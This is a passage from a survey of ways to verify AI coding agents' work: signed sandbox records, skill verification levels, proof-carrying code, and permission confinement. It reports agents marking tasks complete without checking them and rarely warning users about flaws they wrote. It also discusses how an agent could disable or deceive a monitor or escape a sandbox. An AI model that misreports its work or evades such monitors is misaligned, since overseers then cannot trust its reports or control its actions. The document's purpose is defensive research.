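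The host cannot observe what happens inside the virtual machine. If an agent runs a script with a hundred commands, the record contains one entry for the command that the host started, plus entries for anything that crossed a channel. The record could therefore show that the agent changed the date parser without showing whether it tested the parser or which part of a supplier's file it had read. Ghosh rejected monitoring inside the machine because an agent with full control there could stop the monitor or feed it false information. JFrog's collector can capture much more of the session, but it has to run closer to the agent.

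Keeping the signer away from the agent doesn't keep it away from everyone. Ghosh lists who could still forge a record:

| Where the signer runs | Who could forge a record |
|---|---|
| Under the same account as the program that controls the virtual machines | Any program under that account, but not the agent |
| Under its own account on the same computer | The computer's administrator, or anyone who controls the signer's account |
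| As above, with a witness on another computer | The same people, but the witness would catch changes to records it had countersigned |
| Inside an automated GitHub job | The job itself |

All the records in the paper come from setups without a separate account or a witness. Ghosh's demonstration produced 102 signed records, including decisions on seven commands and 39 connections. The records verified correctly, and all 13 end-to-end tests passed. But these were scripted checks of each channel, and nobody has yet instructed a capable agent to try to escape the sandbox. The operator also controls the host, so a client who distrusts the operator would want at least the outside witness.

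### Work marked complete without a check

A process record can also show whether an agent checked its work before handing it back. Khan and Kumar K S mainly studied this, using one developer's sessions with GitHub Copilot's agent in the VS Code editor between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each running from one user prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 of them.

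In 224 episodes (25.1%), a set of rules then detected no check after the last edit, such as running tests, building the program, running the changed script or opening the changed page in a browser.

To measure the rules' accuracy, the first author inspected 30 episodes with each label. The label "unverified" was right in 25 of 30 cases (83.3%) and "verified" in 29 of 30 (96.7%). Correcting for both kinds of error gives

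$$0.251 \times 0.833 + 0.749 \times 0.033 \approx 0.234.$$

The first product is the share of episodes that the rules correctly labelled unverified, and the second is the share they wrongly labelled verified. Their sum, 23.4%, is the estimated share of code-editing episodes that ended without an independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

The agent also kept to-do lists, and of the 322 items it marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. This figure is not corrected for classifier errors, because the audit covered episodes, not to-do items. It may also overstate how often the agent skipped checks, since an agent that marks several items complete and then tests them together would count as having checked none of them in time.

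All the data come from the first author's computer, and the same person audited the labels, so the rates may be quite different for other developers and agents. The developer may also have tested some of the code by hand, which the transcripts wouldn't show. An earlier version of the rules put the unverified share at 42.1%, largely because it missed informal checks. Of the checks in the data, 4.5% were formal tests and 40.3% were runs of the changed code.

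Still, a signed record that an agent marked a task complete is poor evidence that anything confirmed the result. A gate could use the log to require a check after the last edit, but it would also need the outcome of that check, which Khan and Kumar K S's prototype doesn't capture. If the agent repaired the billing program and then reran it, the rules would count the repair as verified even if the program crashed.

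## What can be certified about the code's behaviour

Even a complete and accurate record of how an agent wrote the date helper does not show whether the helper works. Metere (2026) argues in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that a skill, no matter who signed it, is untrusted code until someone has verified its behaviour.

Metere is mainly concerned about the person who approves the agent's actions. If the agent's software can't rely on a skill's description, it needs that person's approval before every irreversible action, such as sending an email. To avoid approval fatigue, Metere wants operators to verify skills in advance, so that the software needs approval only for actions the verification didn't cover.

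### Four levels of verification

In Metere's design, each skill has a signed manifest that lists what the skill may do, such as read one folder or contact one website, and gives the skill's verification level.

| Level | What a skill needs to reach it | What happens when the skill attempts an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing (the default) | A person has to approve it, even if the manifest lists it |
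| Declared | An authorised signer examines the skill and vouches that it stays within its manifest | The software approves listed actions automatically |
| Tested | The skill also passes a test among agents that try to do damage | As for declared, but the software keeps comparing its log with what changed and stops the session if they differ |
| Formal | A machine-checkable proof shows that the skill stays within its manifest | As for tested |

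The operator sets the level before the agent starts, or delegates this to another person or an automated test pipeline. Each signer may attest only up to a maximum level, and the software rejects a manifest with a higher one. For example, a curator who had read the date helper could raise it to "declared" but would need separate authority to mark it "tested". Metere describes the formal level as aspirational.

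The agent can't raise a skill's level. The software fixes all levels before it reads any outside material, so hidden instructions in a supplier's file can't cause the agent to promote its own helper. Metere also prefers four fixed levels to a continuous trust score because an agent might gradually argue its score upward.

The agent can't freely edit a loaded skill, because it could then replace the contents of a verified skill while the skill kept its verification level. The software treats any attempted edit as an irreversible action. A person has to approve it, and the log records the skill's hash before and after. An approved edit creates a new skill, which needs verification before the next session.

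### Comparing the log with what changed

To reach the "tested" level, a skill has to pass a comparison between the log and the files it worked on. The tester records the state of a set of files before and after a run. Let $D$ be the changes that the tester observes, and let $S$ be the actions that the log lists as approved and successfully carried out. Each entry in $D$ or $S$ consists of an operation and its target, and repeated entries count separately. The run passes if

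$$D = S.$$

Suppose the company tests the date helper on a folder with two files, `invoices.csv` and `suppliers.csv`. The helper asks to overwrite `invoices.csv` with corrected dates, the software approves the request and logs it, and nothing else changes. Then

$$D = S = \{(\text{overwrite}, \texttt{invoices.csv})\},$$

and the run passes. Now suppose the helper also overwrites `suppliers.csv` without asking. The log is the same as before, but

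$$D = \{(\text{overwrite}, \texttt{invoices.csv}),\ (\text{overwrite}, \texttt{suppliers.csv})\}.$$

The run fails because the second change has no matching log entry. It would also fail if the log listed a change that never happened, whether someone forged the entry or the write failed unnoticed.

Metere tested the comparison in 27,000 runs with different numbers of files, agents and rounds. Of these, 5,400 had no fault, and each of the other 21,600 had one of four: an unlogged change, a false log entry, an approved action that silently failed, or an action that hit the wrong target. The comparison passed every clean run and detected every fault. This is good evidence that the program makes the comparison correctly, but weak evidence about real attacks, because Metere injected only faults that make $D$ and $S$ differ.

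In another experiment, models from ten families wrote 4,816 hostile requests. Metere's open-source software blocked 76.3% of them and no legitimate requests. Metere says the missed requests weren't really attacks, because the model had refused, produced a malformed request or chosen a harmless operation and target. With those excluded, the software blocked every hostile request. But a request to write harmful content to an approved file also has a harmless-looking operation and target, so the excluded requests may include some real attacks.

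Metere concedes that the comparison can't detect harmful content in an approved file. If the helper writes 4 March into `invoices.csv` where the supplier meant 3 April, or replaces a supplier's bank details with a thief's, $D$ still equals $S$. The comparison also misses a helper that reads a password and leaks it through a hidden channel, since no file changes. A pass therefore shows that the agent's software accurately recorded which files the helper changed, but not that the changes were correct. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the reference software for the design, so an independent test would be more convincing.

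### How often agents write insecure code

Agents often write code that works but has security flaws. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code that contained them, and asked six agents to write replacements. Each vulnerability had three tasks, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the project. The instructions described what the program should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on the original flaw still succeeded.

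The agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but even the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1%. These figures overstate the problem for ordinary code, because the researchers picked places where people had already made security mistakes and favoured difficult cases. Adding a one-sentence reminder to write secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure code from 24.7% to 46.2%.

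The agents did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure. Preventing such an error usually takes a local check, such as checking that a position lies within a list. They did worst on leaks of information that a program should withhold, where only 0.7% of attempts were both working and secure. To prevent a leak, the agent has to work out an unstated policy, such as which customer details a reply may include.

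An agent's own tests may not reveal such flaws. In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a program that imports uploaded files and wrote 33 checks for it. The rebuilt program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests.

Flaws also spread from existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair were identical, except that similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one and flawed in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safe and in 42% when it was flawed. The average gap across the five agents was 35.4 percentage points. Unlike in the EVOMAL experiments, nobody had designed the flawed code to attract copying.

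The researchers then asked three of the agents to review the flawed code they had just written, and the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time on average. Unless asked, none of the five agents warned the user about the flaw in more than 11.8% of cases. Asking for a review before signing should therefore catch many flaws that the agent would otherwise leave unmentioned, though far from all.

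Other measurements vary with the choice of code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models on 80 tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the security tests, and six of the others passed 50% to 53%. Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits from concern about these results. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives a lower figure for flaws in real projects. It summarises a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files on GitHub that carried signs of AI authorship. It reports at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of files, but does not make clear whether this covers all the files or only those in Python.

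None of these figures is a general flaw rate for AI-written code, but they show how much remains unverified when a signature proves only that an agent wrote the code.

### Code that comes with a proof

A recipient can avoid relying on the author altogether if the code comes with a proof. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out this approach in 1997. Necula considered it weak to accept code because a trusted person had produced it, since even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. With proof-carrying code, the recipient needs neither a signature nor any knowledge of who wrote the program:

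1. The recipient publishes a safety policy that defines exactly what the code may do.
2. The producer writes the code and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software works out from the code itself which statement the proof has to establish.
4. The software checks the proof against that statement and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

The third step stops the producer from proving something easier. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give an example in which an operating system lets a user's program work on one entry in an internal table. The entry has a tag at address $a$ and a data word at address $a+8$. The program may read both, but may write to the data word only if the tag's value $t$ is not zero. Leaving out some technical details, the policy guarantees

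$$\mathrm{Pre} = \mathrm{read}(a) \land \mathrm{read}(a+8) \land \big(t \neq 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{write}(a+8)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{read}(x)$ and $\mathrm{write}(x)$ mean that the program may read or write at address $x$.

Consider a program that reads the tag and writes to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The recipient's software goes through its instructions and collects the permissions they need:

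$$\mathrm{VC} = \mathrm{read}(a) \land \big(t \neq 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{write}(a+8)\big).$$

The proof has to show that $\mathrm{Pre}$ implies $\mathrm{VC}$ for every possible starting state. That is easy here, because both parts of $\mathrm{VC}$ already appear in $\mathrm{Pre}$. If the program wrote to the data word without checking the tag, $\mathrm{VC}$ would require $\mathrm{write}(a+8)$ in every case. $\mathrm{Pre}$ doesn't guarantee this when the tag is zero, so the producer couldn't supply a valid proof.

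Unlike a signature, a proof can remain valid after a harmless edit to the code. Most edits make the check fail, but if it still succeeds, the edited code also obeys the policy. The proof doesn't show who wrote the code or whether a newer version exists, so a recipient who needs to know either would still want a signature.

Necula and Lee's software took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check a proof for small programs that filter network traffic. Producing proofs was the main practical difficulty, and they expected that software could not fully automate it in general. Leonardo de Moura, chief architect of the programming and proof language Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that proofs took too much work to write by hand for most software, but that AI is making them practical on a large scale.

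This division of labour suits agents well, because the recipient doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used two AI systems to write proofs about cryptographic code from real products. Lean's checker examines every proof, so an AI system's mistake can waste time but can't get an invalid proof accepted. They first translated the code from the language Rust into Lean, and if that translation is inaccurate, the proof will be about a slightly different program.

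### A proof covers only the property it states

The compression library zlib is a good illustration. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib from C to Lean, passed its test suite and proved a theorem about the result. Write $C(x, \ell)$ for the compressed form of data $x$ at compression level $\ell$, and $U$ for the function that decompresses it. For all data smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level, the theorem states that

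$$U(C(x, \ell)) = x.$$

Users therefore get their original data back, whatever it contains. Tests could not establish this, because there are too many possible inputs to try.

The theorem doesn't cover some properties that users may take for granted. It doesn't guarantee that compression makes data smaller, since a program that left all data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover what happens when $U$ receives a damaged or malicious file that $C$ didn't produce.

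Later testing of the verified code found two bugs, according to an account quoted in jmason.ie (2026). One, in a part of the code that had no specification, let an attacker make the program unavailable. The other was a memory error in the C++ software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assume to be correct. The tester, who used Claude and a tool that generates unusual inputs, still judged the code remarkably robust and errors very hard to find. Neither bug contradicts the theorem, but a user who took "proved correct" to mean free of bugs would have been wrong.

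The date helper has the same problem in a simpler form. An agent could prove that its parser exactly reverses a function that writes dates with the month first. The proof would be valid, but the billing program would still misread dates from a supplier who puts the day first. The proof can't establish which order the supplier uses, so somebody has to state it.

A more useful theorem would cover how the helper chooses the order. It could state that if any date's first number is above 12 and no date's second number is, the helper reads the whole file with the day first. It could also state that if no date shows which order is used, the helper reports the file as ambiguous instead of guessing. A reviewer would then have to judge whether those two sentences describe what the company wants, which is much easier than reading all the code. The reviewer would also have to notice missing cases, such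 as a file that mixes both orders.

### Trusting the tools that check

A proof is only as trustworthy as the tools that check it and turn the code into a running program. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made the classic argument for distrusting such tools in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Metere cites the lecture to support the view that origin alone doesn't justify trust.

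Thompson described an altered version of a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. When it compiled the system's login program, it added a secret way in. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it put the same alterations into the new compiler. Whoever altered the compiler could then remove the alterations from its source code. Someone who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong, yet every compiler built with the altered one would keep adding the secret way in.

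A company that checks an agent's proofs faces the same risk. An altered proof checker could accept a false proof about the date helper, and an altered compiler could turn correctly verified source code into a harmful program. Reading the helper's code more carefully wouldn't reveal either alteration.

With Necula's method, the recipient does not need to trust the producer's compiler, because the proof is about the machine code that will run. The recipient still has to trust the proof checker, the safety policy and the assumptions about how the processor behaves. Necula and Lee therefore wanted a checker simple enough that people could easily confirm it was correct.

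Lean also keeps its proof checker small, and others have written their own versions of it. Lean (2026) lists the original in C++ and independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself. If a company runs several, an error or alteration in one is unlikely to get a false proof past the rest. Running several checkers wouldn't have exposed the memory error found in the zlib tests, though. They could all have been right to accept the proof, because the error was in the software that ran the program afterwards.

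Most companies will download these tools instead of writing them, and will probably rely on a signature to confirm that the download is genuine. Companies that use proofs therefore still need signing keys, but they can depend less on the keys that sign individual skills and more on the keys that sign a few widely used tools, which many more people can examine.

### New tools without new permissions

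A company can also limit what unverified code can do. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define "Tool Integrity" as the requirement that a component do only what it declares. For example, a date helper declared to read one file and return dates should be unable to read the user's login keys. Tool Integrity is one of four properties they consider necessary for a secure agent, and none of the 11 defences they reviewed fully provides all four.

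Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system that applies a related rule to tools that agents write for themselves. An agent can register a new tool without asking anyone, but registration gives it no new permissions over existing files, accounts or services. Let $A$ be the set of actions the agent can ask for and $P$ its permissions over existing resources. After the agent registers the date helper,

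$$A' = A \cup \{\text{date helper}\}, \qquad P' = P.$$

The date helper can affect files or contact websites only by sending requests to Agent libOS. The system grants a request only if the agent already has permission for that resource, the current task allows the action, enough of the agent's budget remains, and a fixed rule or a person approves. A person's approval can't replace a missing permission. If the agent has no permission to contact outside websites, an infected helper can't leak credentials over the network, even if every scanner and reviewer missed the harmful code.

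*AgenticOS* has the operating system check and sign each new skill before an agent can use it. Zhang's system needs no such step, so an agent can use a new tool at once. The operator's main decision is which permissions to give the agent, and that doesn't have to change each time the agent writes a new tool.

Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks, in some of which agents registered and ran their own tools. None of the 119 recorded effects was unauthorised, and the system refused no legitimate action. With a simple wrapper that passed tool calls through, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorised. The wrapper was a deliberately weak comparison, and the scripts fixed in advance what the agents would try. The results show that the checks work on these cases, but not how well they would stop a capable agent looking for a way round them. In 12 further runs with a real model, Zhang observed no safety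 violations.

The rule covers only actions that go through Agent libOS. Zhang doesn't claim that the system isolates programs as strongly as an operating system's kernel could, or that it can confine every program an agent might write. If the operator also lets the agent run ordinary programs, one of them could use Git with all the authority of the user's account. Zhou's certificates for an agent's tools have a similar weakness when the agent has a shell.

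An infected helper can also misuse permissions the agent already has. If the agent may send files to a supplier, the helper might try to send that supplier another customer's invoices. Agent libOS therefore labels sensitive data and checks separately whether a recipient is cleared to receive it. Neither check would stop the helper from swapping days and months in dates, since that requires no extra permission and sends nothing to the wrong place.
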